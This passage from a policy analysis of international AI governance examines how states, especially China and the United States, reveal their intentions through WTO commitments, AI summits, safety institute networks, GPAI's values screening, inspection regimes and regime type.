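The favourable reading relies on the commitments the members could enforce. China cut its tariffs substantially and rewrote many laws. In 2018 the trade specialists James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu reviewed the complaints against China and concluded that it had a reasonably good record of responding to rulings against it. For example, it dropped its export quotas on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, after losing a case in 2014.

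The rare earths example has since become less encouraging. Wu reported that China imposed new export controls on them in 2025 in response to American tariffs. By then the United States had spent years blocking appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped hearing cases in 2019. An exploiter would take advantage of weaker enforcement, but a cooperator might also retaliate if it thought its partner had already broken the rules. So the episode doesn't show which type China is.

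China's WTO membership suggests that the other members learned a good deal about how China treats specific, enforceable rules and much less about its wider aims. Those aims may also have changed after China joined, because Xi Jinping came to power eleven years later. The case is weak evidence against starting small, because the members gave China most of what it wanted at entry and kept little to offer for good conduct later.

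### China at the AI summits and outside the network

Britain faced the same choice before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged her successor Rishi Sunak to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that nobody could expect it to keep its agreements. Sunak answered that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

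According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), China sent academics led by a vice minister and signed the summit's declaration, which supported an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. But the hosts limited what they exposed to China, which did not take part in the smaller meeting on the second day, where governments and companies discussed testing models before release.

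The summit could not show whether Truss was right about China's promises, because the declaration contained almost no commitments that a state could break. Six months later, at the next summit, in Seoul, the Chinese company Zhipu AI made a firmer promise when it joined other companies in pledging to publish plans for managing severe risks. Other governments could check whether it met the early 2025 deadline, but that would tell them more about Zhipu than about the Chinese government.

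Governments also agreed at Seoul to build a network of AI safety institutes, but China was not among them. When the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the same ten renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

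DigiChina lists several possible reasons for China's absence. China's bureaucracy may have been slow to create an institute, the organizers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. A state's absence can be as hard to interpret as its refusal of a treaty, and here outsiders don't know whether China stayed away or the organizers kept it out. Some Chinese experts did attend parts of the San Francisco meeting as individuals.

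China announced its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, shortly before the Paris summit in February 2025. The consortium of eight institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, says it represents China in dealings with institutes abroad. Several members already worked on testing and standards. DigiChina found no clear sign that the association was a formal government office, so it was uncertain whether its agreements would commit the government.

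The association is reasonable evidence that China wants to take part in these discussions. It is weaker evidence of China's motives, because it was easy to set up and China would want to know how other countries test their models whether it planned to cooperate or to exploit what it learned. The members would learn more by giving the association a joint testing task and comparing its results with their own.

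### What the 2026 talks have revealed so far

The United States and China have meanwhile started talking directly. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Shortly afterward, at the Washington summit, the two countries set up the formal dialogue and the incident channel. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year.

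George Chen, a consultant at the Asia Group, suggested in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that the two sides might begin with something relatively easy, because early results could build trust. But he had farm trade in mind, and named AI and chip controls among the contentious issues.

The Shenzhen summit produced modest results on AI. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favored "at least minimum guardrails" but said they had not discussed what that meant. The leaders' positions on regulation and human control had changed little since September, judging by Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

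The most specific result was the agreement to keep humans in charge of major military AI decisions. Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Each side will learn little about the other from the agreement unless they find a way to check compliance. A satellite can't show whether an officer reviewed an AI system's recommendation, or how carefully, and a government could remove the human from the process by changing the software.

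The incident channel could show more about a rival's intentions. Reporting a serious failure in one's own models is embarrassing and may reveal what those models can do, so a prompt report would be some evidence of good faith. If one side already knew of an incident through its intelligence services, the other's silence would also be informative. But until the two governments agree on what must be reported, either can explain its silence by saying that an incident was too minor. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements before the Shenzhen meeting did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

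Beijing is learning about Washington too. Three days before the meeting, the United States announced its new chip controls on data centres that serve Chinese companies. AsiaOne reported that, after the meeting, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chinese officials could take this as ordinary caution or as a sign that the United States wants to stay ahead permanently.

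Some of what the talks reveal may also become outdated. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Even if he was right, a record built on the two leaders' relationship would be of little use for predicting their successors' intentions.

### Inspection, and when behaviour can replace intentions

A state's decision to admit inspectors is itself evidence of its intentions. For decades the Soviet Union resisted on-site inspections, which it called a pretext for spying, but it accepted them in the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. The change reassured Western governments partly because earlier Soviet leaders had found inspections so unacceptable.

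This signal comes only from methods that need consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres. Some, such as satellite imagery, need little or no access to the suspected state's territory. Others need the state's approval, and a third group depends on rules about AI hardware. Satellite images can show what a state is doing, but the state doesn't choose to appear in them, so its appearance is not evidence of what it wants. A request to inspect a data centre can produce two pieces of evidence, the state's answer and, if it agrees, what the inspectors find.

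Good enough inspection would make a partner's intentions less important. Suppose the members think there is a 40% chance that a partner would try to cheat, and inspectors would catch 90% of attempts in time to stop them. The chance of a successful violation is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%. To be equally safe without inspection, the members would have to be 96% sure that the partner wouldn't try to cheat. If inspectors caught only half of the attempts, the chance of a successful violation would be 20%, and the partner's intentions would still matter a great deal.

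Current methods come close to the first case only for some agreements. Members could use satellites to check a promise not to build new large data centres, without knowing much about a government's motives. A limit on training at declared sites is harder to check, because inspectors have to establish what the chips are computing as well as count them. For that kind of limit, or one low enough to cover small clusters, members would still have to rely partly on their judgement of a rival's intentions.

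The time it takes to discover a violation also matters. A year may be soon enough if the violator has gained a small commercial advantage, but it would be too late if the violator had built a system that gave it lasting military superiority.

### Partial membership

States can offer partial membership. Adan and colleagues propose three tiers for the network of institutes. Core members would have established institutes, full votes and access to all shared resources, and would need strong cybersecurity. Associate members would join working groups and see selected material, but would not vote. Observers would contribute to particular projects. The paper suggests that Chinese researchers, university centres or technical organizations could take part as associates or observers if governments were reluctant to admit the Chinese state.

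| Form of participation | What the members could learn | What they expose |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | What a state says and whom it sends | Discussions |
| Working group on one task | Whether it does honest work that others can check | Material for that task |
| Associate member | How it handles selected information, and whether it reports its own failures | Selected resources and some influence over drafts |
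| Core member | How it votes and acts when the rules are costly to it | All shared resources, a vote and possibly a veto |

The summits might suit a different arrangement. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) proposes one track on governing the most advanced AI and another, open to more countries, on using AI in the public interest. Leading AI states would belong to the first track, decide its agenda and choose the summits' hosts. The suggested entry criteria for that track include a country's AI capabilities and its jurisdiction over leading developers, which China would meet easily. China could therefore have a full say at the summits, where governments mostly talk, and a lesser role in the network, where a bad partner could learn more. The memo's many contributors include Duncan Snidal, one of the three scholars behind the rational design framework, and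 Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who was due to speak at the launch of China's safety association. Work like this lets the two sides learn a little about each other's thinking at almost no risk.

A lower tier can cause resentment. Russia had a joint council with NATO from 1997 but did not consider it an adequate substitute for influence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that formal tiers may disappoint states that expected more. Founders could reduce the resentment by publishing the conditions for moving up, but those conditions would need to require more than a clean record. An exploiter could keep a clean record for years as an observer, because it would have little to gain by misbehaving. Reporting an embarrassing failure or opening a data centre to inspectors would be harder to fake.

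Fixed-term working groups for specific projects are probably the best place to start with a rival. Adan and colleagues recommend them for trying out new associates and observers. If a partner behaves badly, the members don't have to go through the difficult process of agreeing to expel it, because they can decline to start another project with it when the current one ends.

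## Screening by shared values: the OECD AI Principles and the Global Partnership on AI

Hardly any AI body has tried to start with limited cooperation with a rival. Several Western-led ones have instead chosen members for sharing certain values, usually those in the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The OECD wrote the principles to guide policy, but they became a membership test after 2020, when the new Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) used them to define what its members had in common.

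### What the principles ask of a government

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for anyone who builds or operates AI and five recommendations for governments. The principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The recommendations are to invest in research, support the data and computing that AI needs, adapt rules, prepare workers and cooperate with other countries.

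A group of more than fifty experts did the preparatory work in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers adopted the text in May 2019. The OECD has revised it twice, updating the definition of an AI system in 2023 and adding passages on misinformation, misuse and the environment in 2024. Under another clause added in 2024, people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

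The Recommendation is not legally binding, although the OECD expects adhering governments to do their best to carry it out. Many of its clauses apply only "as appropriate" or where feasible. It doesn't cap training, require inspections or penalise anyone. In the screening model, states therefore give up almost nothing by joining.

The OECD Recommendation on AI also invites all governments that have not adhered to it to do so. According to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019), the first adherents were the OECD's 36 members at the time and six partner countries. The OECD now counts 47 adherents. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, adhered in June 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025).

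### How the text became a condition of entry

GPAI began as an idea within the G7 group of rich democracies. Its fifteen founding members were the European Union and fourteen countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Mexico and Singapore. In the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they promised to support AI consistent with human rights, fundamental freedoms and "our shared democratic values", and cited the OECD text for what those values were.

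By 2022 this screening had become a formal procedure. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), an applicant had to confirm that it endorsed the OECD's values. A state that had not adhered to the Recommendation could accept the same principles in an annex. Members then assessed the applicant's commitment, its record of promoting AI grounded in human rights, and the expertise of AI specialists in its region. If any member objected, admission required a two-thirds vote.

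The rules also provided for members whose conduct changed after they joined. A simple majority on either of two committees could open a review of whether a member was acting consistently with the shared values, and two thirds of the ministers could then expel it. In principle, this addresses a weakness of testing a state only once, though institutions seldom use such powers.

In 2023 GPAI's members failed to agree on a new arrangement for its secretariat, which the OECD hosted, and the next year they merged GPAI with the OECD's own work on AI. Under the terms in GPAI (2024), every OECD country automatically joined on an equal footing with GPAI's existing members, even if it had never applied, which made 44 countries in all. New members would need the consensus of the whole group instead of two thirds, so each country that had joined automatically could veto later applicants.

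GPAI's members are now 46 countries and the European Union. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists three conditions for joining. A country must adhere to the Recommendation, show that it plays a "proactive role" in advancing responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate knowledgeable experts. It must also pay €20,000 a year, a negligible sum for a government. While members consider an application, they may invite the country to take part in meetings. They can then observe how it behaves, but a country has little to gain from behaving badly in GPAI's meetings.

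The two newest members, Malta and Saudi Arabia, joined in February 2026. GPAI (2026) called expansion "on the basis of shared values" an important objective. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia had submitted more than sixty policies to the OECD's public database, the third-largest contribution of any country. Compiling them takes some work, but a government that planned to exploit its partners could do it as easily as any other.

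Saudi Arabia's admission shows that a member does not have to be a democracy, even if the founders intended otherwise in 2020. Either the members now take "shared values" to mean agreement with the OECD AI Principles, or they gave more weight to something else, such as Saudi Arabia's large investments in AI.

### Words that excluded states can endorse

In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its AI principles, the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed a set of principles drawn from them. The G20 version kept the clause about the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. China and Russia had therefore endorsed this language a year before GPAI's founders used it to describe what made their group distinctive.

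The G20 endorsement was weaker than adherence. The G20 supported the five principles but only took note of the recommendations to governments. Its endorsement also did not bring China or Russia into the OECD's reviews of how adherents implement the text. But those reviews are a light burden, since after the next one the OECD need only report once every ten years.

An example with invented numbers shows how little such an endorsement reveals. Suppose the members think an applicant is as likely to be a cooperator as an exploiter, and that 98% of cooperators and 95% of exploiters would endorse the principles. An endorsement raises the probability that the applicant is a cooperator from 50% to

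0.98 / (0.98 + 0.95),

or about 51%. A refusal would lower it to 29%, which is a much bigger change, but the members would rarely see one.

A government's conduct at home is better evidence of its values than its signature. Outsiders can partly observe whether it uses AI to track its critics, and a government that relies on such tracking would have a lot to lose by stopping. GPAI's second condition partly tests conduct, but a government could play a "proactive role" just by holding conferences and publishing strategy papers.

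Even a reliable test of respect for rights would address a different question from the one behind M2. A government might protect its citizens' privacy and still seek military dominance through AI, while one that censors its population might keep to a limit on AI training because it fears losing a race. A values test helps the founders of a training limit only if states that respect rights at home also tend to show restraint abroad. Whether democracies keep their agreements more reliably needs separate evidence.

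If the Recommendation's text excludes hardly any states, members have to screen applicants by vote. China could accept all of the Recommendation and pay the dues, and a single member's objection would still keep it out. As with NATO's loosely worded criteria, an outsider couldn't tell whether that member doubted China's values or simply did not want a rival to join.

### A binding treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, turned similar values into law in May 2024, when it adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes it as the first legally binding treaty of its kind and notes that countries outside Europe can join. Those that did not help draft it need an invitation, which requires the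 unanimous consent of the parties.

Signing the Council of Europe's AI convention signals an intention to join, but only ratifying it creates obligations. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Japan, Canada, Israel and Uruguay. As of October 2026, only the European Union had ratified it. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* explains that the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Two years after it opened for signature, the convention therefore still needed at least four more ratifications.

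That gap suggests that a binding promise distinguishes between states better than a declaration does, although ordinary parliamentary business probably explains some of the delay. The one ratification, by the European Union, is less impressive than it looks because it required little that was new. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, which it had already passed. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised this problem about compliance.

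The convention also lets each party choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies, which build nearly all frontier AI, or address the risks by other measures. The European Union and Norway chose to apply the obligations, while Ukraine chose other measures. The treaty does not cover national defence.

### Do bodies that test values have different priorities?

Guey and colleagues, whose classification of fifteen AI instruments and institutions by entry rule appeared earlier, also measured what each one emphasises. They scored the founding documents 0, 0.5 or 1 on several themes and combined five of the scores in an index:

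orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

The index runs from −2, for a body concerned only with rights and safety, to +3, for one concerned only with sovereignty, development and openness. The averages of the published scores by entry rule are as follows.

| Entry rule | Instruments and institutions | Average orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | GPAI, network of AI safety institutes, G7 Hiroshima Process, Council of Europe convention | −1.25 |
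| Capability | OECD AI Principles | −1.00 |
| Regional | EU AI Act, ASEAN guide, African Union strategy | −0.17 |
| Club | Bletchley summit, Seoul summit, BRICS statement | +0.17 |
| Open to all states | UN dialogue and scientific panel, UNESCO recommendation, China's 2023 initiative, WAICO | +1.13 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that bodies which screen by values lean towards rights and safety, while open ones are more likely to emphasise sovereignty and development. The average scores fit this, but the individual scores suggest that the entry rule may not be what matters. The EU AI Act, which has a regional rule, has the lowest score, −2. WAICO shares the highest score, +2, with the statement by BRICS, a club of emerging economies that includes China and Russia. All eight of the Western or like-minded bodies score below zero, whatever their entry rule, and none of the other seven does.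 Who leads a body therefore predicts its orientation better than how it admits members. Who founded a body may explain both its values test and its concern for rights.

Coding the OECD principles as gated by capability is hard to defend, because the text invites every government to adhere and requires no particular capability. Moving them to the values group would barely change that group's average, from −1.25 to −1.20. Treating them as open would lower the average for open bodies from +1.13 to +0.70, which narrows the contrast but doesn't remove it.

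The sample is a bigger limitation. Guey and colleagues chose fifteen prominent cases to represent four political blocs, while another inventory of the field found more than a hundred bodies. They have not tested whether independent coders would give the same scores. Two of the four open cases are Chinese initiatives. Guey and colleagues scored WAICO from a proposal, before Oman signed WAICO's founding agreement in July 2026 as one of 29 founding members, according to Times of Oman's *Oman signs agreement to become founding member of Global AI Cooperation Organisation* (2026).

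The index also combines rights and safety into one score. A body that worked only on privacy could score the same as one that worked only on preventing loss of control, so the study can't show that like-minded groups do more about the dangers of frontier AI. The index measures only what founding documents emphasise, so the study also can't show what members later do.

### Kinship or prediction

Two explanations could account for a values test. The first comes from Schimmelfennig's work on how NATO and the European Union expanded after the Cold War. He argued that these organizations represent a community of liberal states and admit other states once they have adopted the community's values and norms. Some EU members had little to gain from admitting poorer eastern countries. In his account, they went along because supporters of enlargement reminded them of the principles they had always professed,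 and they could not oppose it without looking hypocritical. Guey and colleagues similarly call GPAI membership "a declaration of political kinship".

The second explanation, from M2, is that members can't observe an applicant's intentions, so they use its values as a clue to whether it will keep its promises. On this view, members don't particularly want similar partners, and would stop screening by values if they had a better clue.

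Both explanations predict a group of liberal states, so a list of members can't distinguish them. Other evidence could.

| Evidence | If members want states like themselves | If members use values to predict conduct |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant has different values but a long record of keeping similar agreements | They keep it out | They let it in |
| The body asks for no binding promises and shares nothing sensitive | They test values anyway | They have little reason to test |
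| A member breaks its promises to other members while its politics at home stay the same | They tolerate it | They review its membership |

GPAI is a case of the second kind. Under its 2022 rules, membership created no legally binding obligations and GPAI would not work on national defence. An exploiter could have gained very little from joining, yet the founders still screened for shared values, which favours Schimmelfennig's explanation. However, they might have been choosing partners for more demanding cooperation later.

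Saudi Arabia's admission fits neither explanation well. A community of liberal democracies would have kept it out, and members trying to judge how it would behave would have wanted more than a signature and a set of uploaded policies. Perhaps GPAI began as a group of states with shared values and has grown since then because its members wanted wider influence.

Records of failed applications would help most, particularly if they showed why members objected. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* mentions another useful source, an index of countries' progress in implementing the Recommendation. The informational explanation would gain support if GPAI's members admitted countries that scored well and questioned those that scored badly, whatever their politics, and would lose support if the scores made no difference to their votes. On the present evidence, GPAI's values test looks more like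 a way of defining a community than of finding out what states intend.

### What like-minded members could agree on

The OECD adopted the principles only about eight months after its experts first met, and the G20 took them up a month later. A small group wrote the text and a larger, more divided one accepted most of it, much as Downs and colleagues would recommend. The European Union, the United States, the Council of Europe and the United Nations now use the OECD's definition of an AI system in laws or guidance, which makes it easier to compare their rules. GPAI's members have since built shared resources, including a database of AI policies and a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and support a system through which developers voluntarily report how they manage risks.

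Shared values may not have been necessary for much of this. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. China was among them, but the United States was not a member at the time and had not adopted the recommendation after it rejoined in 2023. A nearly universal body therefore agreed on a non-binding text about AI and human rights only two years after the OECD adopted its principles. Shared values also did not prevent the dispute among GPAI's members over the secretariat.

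The Carnegie Endowment expects some tasks to be feasible only among countries with common values and objectives, and others to need nearly every country. Willing countries can start comparing policies and agreeing on definitions on their own, but a limit on frontier AI can't start that way, and GPAI has no influence over Chinese developers.

The test has also not committed the states that passed it to any restraint. The United States adopted the OECD principles in 2019 and helped found GPAI a year later. Its president broke no promise to either body when he opposed new regulation of advanced AI in September 2026.

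## Whether a state's political system reveals its AI intentions

When Liz Truss urged Rishi Sunak to withdraw China's invitation to Bletchley, her argument was largely about the kind of government China has. Her argument rests on a common belief that democracies make safer partners in AI than autocracies do. If that belief is right, founders can screen states very easily, because anyone can look up how a country chooses its leaders.

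There are several reasons to think a state's political system reveals its AI intentions. In a democracy, journalists, opposition politicians and unhappy officials can expose a secret violation. Voters can remove a leader who breaks a promise, a penalty that political scientists call an audience cost. Independent courts can hold a government to its own laws. Democracies have also very rarely fought wars against each other, which some scholars attribute to shared norms and others to the limits that elections place on leaders.

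Most of this evidence is about how a state will behave rather than what it wants. A free press mainly reduces uncertainty about behaviour, since it makes cheating harder to hide whatever the government's aims are. Voters and courts may stop a leader who would like to cheat. Peace among democracies is the closest to evidence about aims, but the finding covers only pairs of democracies, and democracies have fought many wars against autocracies. It gives Beijing no reason to expect restraint from Washington, and it doesn't show which of the two would break an AI agreement first.

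### Whether democracies keep their agreements better

Democracies sign and ratify more environmental treaties than other states, as Neumayer found in *Do Democracies Exhibit Stronger International Environmental Commitment?* (2002). They are also better at filing the reports that some treaties require. But filing a report takes little effort, and researchers have had more trouble showing that democracies achieve better environmental results.

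Even a good compliance record is hard to interpret, because states choose which treaties to join. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017) argue in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design* that democratic leaders expect breaking a binding treaty to hurt them politically at home, and so may avoid one they might break. Suppose ten democracies and ten autocracies consider a treaty, and three in each group would break it. (All the figures in this section's examples are invented.) If those three democracies stay out and all ten autocracies sign, the democracies that signed will have a 100% compliance record and the autocracies 70%, although the two groups of ten were equally reliable. But a democracy's signature on a binding treaty would then be stronger evidence that it will comply than an autocracy's.

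Elections could also make promises less reliable. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, point out that frequent changes of leader may make it harder for democracies to make long-term commitments. The evidence is fairly reassuring. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found that democracies have more consistent foreign policies because their rules limit what a new leader can change. Their data cover leadership changes from 1918 to 2018, according to Rice University's *New Rice book*. McGillivray and Smith (2004), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, found that a new leader tends to disrupt an autocracy's trade relations but hardly affects a democracy's.

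Courts may matter as much as elections. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000), the study of International Monetary Fund rules mentioned earlier, found that governments with a reputation for respecting the rule of law at home were more likely to comply. The explanation is that investors prefer predictable countries, so a government with a good reputation could lose investment by breaking the rules. That pressure might not help an AI limit, since investors could well reward a country whose companies had gained a secret lead. The rule of law is also distinct from democracy. Singapore, for example, has well-regarded commercial courts but has had the same governing party since 1959.

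In *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium*, Dothan, Kovac and Spruk claim more broadly that democracies usually obey international law when they deal with each other but may stop when they deal with autocracies. Their evidence comes from votes on 188 United Nations resolutions about violations of international law. These votes are a weak measure of compliance, because a state that condemns another's violation may still commit its own. One of their scores also multiplies each vote by how far the voter's institutions differ from the violator's, so regime type is partly built into the score. If the claim is right, it is bad news for any AI agreement that includes China, because the United States would also comply less than it does in agreements with other democracies.

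### Autocrats who can lose office too

Comparisons of this kind often treat very different autocracies as one group. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argues that most autocrats depend on senior officials or officers who can remove them. Whether those people dare depends on who controls the secret police and whether they would keep their own jobs afterwards. Nikita Khrushchev did not control the Soviet secret police. His colleagues ousted him in 1964, and nearly all of them stayed in office. Argentina's military junta removed three of its own leaders between 1976 and 1983.

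Weeks found, using records of military disputes, that democracies were no better than most autocracies at making credible threats. They did do better than regimes built around one person, where officials can't easily organise against the leader, and states too new or unstable for outsiders to judge. But these findings about threats may not apply to promises, because officials who would punish a leader for backing down in public might applaud one who had secretly broken an AI agreement and pulled ahead.

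*Can you trust a dictator* (Chyzh, 2014) studied treaties directly and reached a similar result. Most autocracies complied about as well as democracies. The exception was a type Chyzh calls "bossism", in which one person dominates a ruling party. Bosses were more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to keep them, so an eager applicant of this kind should worry founders. States of every type also complied less when their partner was a boss.

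China may now be close to that type. It abolished its limit on presidential terms in 2018, and in 2022 Xi Jinping filled the party's top committee with allies. Still, Chyzh's finding is an average over many agreements, most of which had much lower stakes than a limit on frontier AI would.

Schmid writes in *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation* that nobody has systematically investigated whether autocracies comply less than democracies. That seems a little harsh, but the existing studies do use very different measures. Schmid's own survey experiment would at least ask 2,000 senior officials in ten countries, both democracies and autocracies, about the same hypothetical treaties.

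### Why policies at home can build trust abroad

Political systems rarely change, so they provide little evidence of what a particular government is planning. Policies change more often. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022) argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that leaders' choices at home shape their reputations abroad.

Domestic policy has one big advantage as a signal between rivals. A state that cuts its arms is in danger if its rival doesn't, so even a cooperator may refuse to go first. The benefits of freeing political prisoners, by contrast, hardly depend on what a foreign government does next. Suppose a policy is worth 4 to a government that wants it. To the extent that the payoff depends on the rival, the government would lose 6 if the rival took advantage. If a share b of the payoff does not depend on the rival, the worst the government can expect is

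4b − 6(1 − b),

which is positive when b is above 0.6. Beyond that point a government that wants the policy will adopt it however little it trusts the rival. A government that refuses can no longer blame its fear of being cheated, so refusal becomes informative too.

Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms are the best-known example. In 1986 and 1987 he released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile, let more Soviet Jews emigrate and loosened censorship. Western officials who had dismissed Soviet arms proposals began to think the country was really changing, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles followed in December 1987. It is hard to say how much the reforms contributed to the treaty, because Gorbachev was also making large concessions on missiles.

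The signal also works only if a government's aims at home are related to its aims abroad. The domestic policy need not be liberal. After a military coup in South Korea in 1961, American officials worried that the coup's leader, Park Chung-hee, might be a secret communist. His harsh crackdown on communists reassured them because it showed that he shared Washington's main aim.

AI policies tend to meet one of these conditions at the expense of the other.

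| Policy at home | Does its payoff depend on the rival? | What it suggests about keeping an AI limit |
|---|---|---|
| Censoring chatbots | Hardly | Very little |
| Protecting consumers from AI fraud | Hardly | Very little |
| Making developers pass outside safety tests | Partly, because tests can delay a release | A fair amount, if a failed test has consequences |
| Capping training without waiting for others | Almost entirely | A great deal, but a cooperator would rarely risk it |

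Mandatory outside testing is probably the most useful of these. A government can want it to keep its own citizens safe, and if it holds back a leading company's model after a failed test, it gives up some of the advantage an exploiter would want.

### Two readings of China's AI policy

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Many must also go through a security assessment. The rules don't cover systems that developers keep in-house, where a state planning to break a training limit would be working.

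Experts at the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, seem sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Some of them, such as Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council, have good access to the leadership. Some of the association's member institutions have tested whether models could help someone make dangerous chemicals.

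The China Media Project is much more sceptical. It points out that the State Council's 2017 plan for AI listed greater international standing as the main benefit, ahead of security and economic growth. An expert commentary on a later safety framework said the framework would help "gain international trust" and so prepare Chinese AI to expand abroad. Chinese models also suppress speech that the Communist Party considers sensitive. Xi has promised the world more open-source AI, and it would be awkward to break that promise if models that anyone can download turned out to be dangerous.

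These accounts could both be right, because the hopeful evidence from Singer and colleagues is mostly about a group of experts, while the sceptical evidence is mostly about the state. Like the sceptics, Singer and colleagues think the government backs the association mainly to gain a part in global discussions. As of June 2025, they saw few signs that the association would test models for the government at home.

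Political control is also poor evidence that China would break an AI limit. A ruling party that can't tolerate a critical chatbot has its own reasons to fear AI that nobody can control, though it may also want to be the first to control powerful AI. Its rules on what chatbots can say are consistent with either motive. Founders would learn more if Chinese regulators delayed a leading company's model because it was dangerous, or stopped the company from releasing it for anyone to download.

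### The same test for the United States

American AI policy has shifted with the presidency. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Singer and colleagues note that his administration, which emphasised AI's opportunities over its dangers, then turned the American safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

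Leeds and Mattes found that democracies usually avoid such reversals. But their explanation relies on rules that make policy hard to change, and an executive order needs no vote in Congress. Other governments could trust a training limit more if Congress had written it into law.

Reporting test results is a small burden on developers whatever China does, so fear of falling behind is a weak explanation for dropping the requirement. But dropping it, like refusing a treaty, could reflect a dislike of regulation or a low estimate of the danger as easily as a wish to dominate, so the reversal doesn't show that the United States would exploit an agreement.

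In February 2025, China signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit, while the United States and Britain declined to. The declaration was not binding, so China gave up little by signing it, and the refusals don't show how the United States and Britain would behave under a binding limit. The signatures are therefore weak evidence for ranking China above the two democracies.

The mechanisms that are supposed to make democracies reliable may also be weakening. Hyde and Saunders (2025), in *The Unconstrained Future of World Order*, argue that fragmented media, extreme polarization and the growth of presidential power since 2001 have left American presidents with almost no domestic constraints on what they do abroad. They compare the result to the foreign policy of a personalist regime, the kind of regime that Weeks found least able to make credible threats. They are describing a trend, and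 American courts, journalists and elections still expose and reverse a good deal of what presidents do. But foreign confidence in American commitments also seems to be falling. Research by Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin, reported in Oxford DPIR's *America's deep political divisions eroding trust, new study finds*, found that polarization lowered that confidence whichever party was in power.

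### From group averages to particular states

Suppose 70% of democracies and 40% of autocracies would keep an AI limit, probably a wider gap than the research supports. Ten democracies and five autocracies want to join, and the founders admit only democracies.

| | Would keep the limit | Would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten democracies, admitted | 7 | 3 |
| Five autocracies, shut out | 2 | 3 |

If the founders admitted everyone, 60% of the members would keep the limit. The democracy test raises that to 70%, but it admits half of the violators and excludes two states that would have kept the limit. A test of conduct, such as requiring members to accept inspectors, could do better. If 80% of the compliant states and 30% of the violators would accept inspectors, this rule would admit an average of about seven compliant states and two violators, so 80% of the members would be compliant. Founders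 often make exceptions to a democracy test, and American-led AI groups already include some states that are not democracies.

Averages are most useful to founders choosing among many similar states, none of them essential, but a limit on frontier AI depends mainly on the United States and China. If the two states decide independently, these figures give a 28% chance (0.7 × 0.4) that a democracy and an autocracy would both keep the limit. Adding more democracies to the group doesn't raise that chance.

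States with the same type of political system also differ a lot. In *Democratic differences*, Rickard (2010) found that democracies varied substantially in how well they complied with trade rules, and linked this variation to their electoral systems. The two leading AI powers are unusual even among states of their own type, because few other states could punish them for breaking an agreement.

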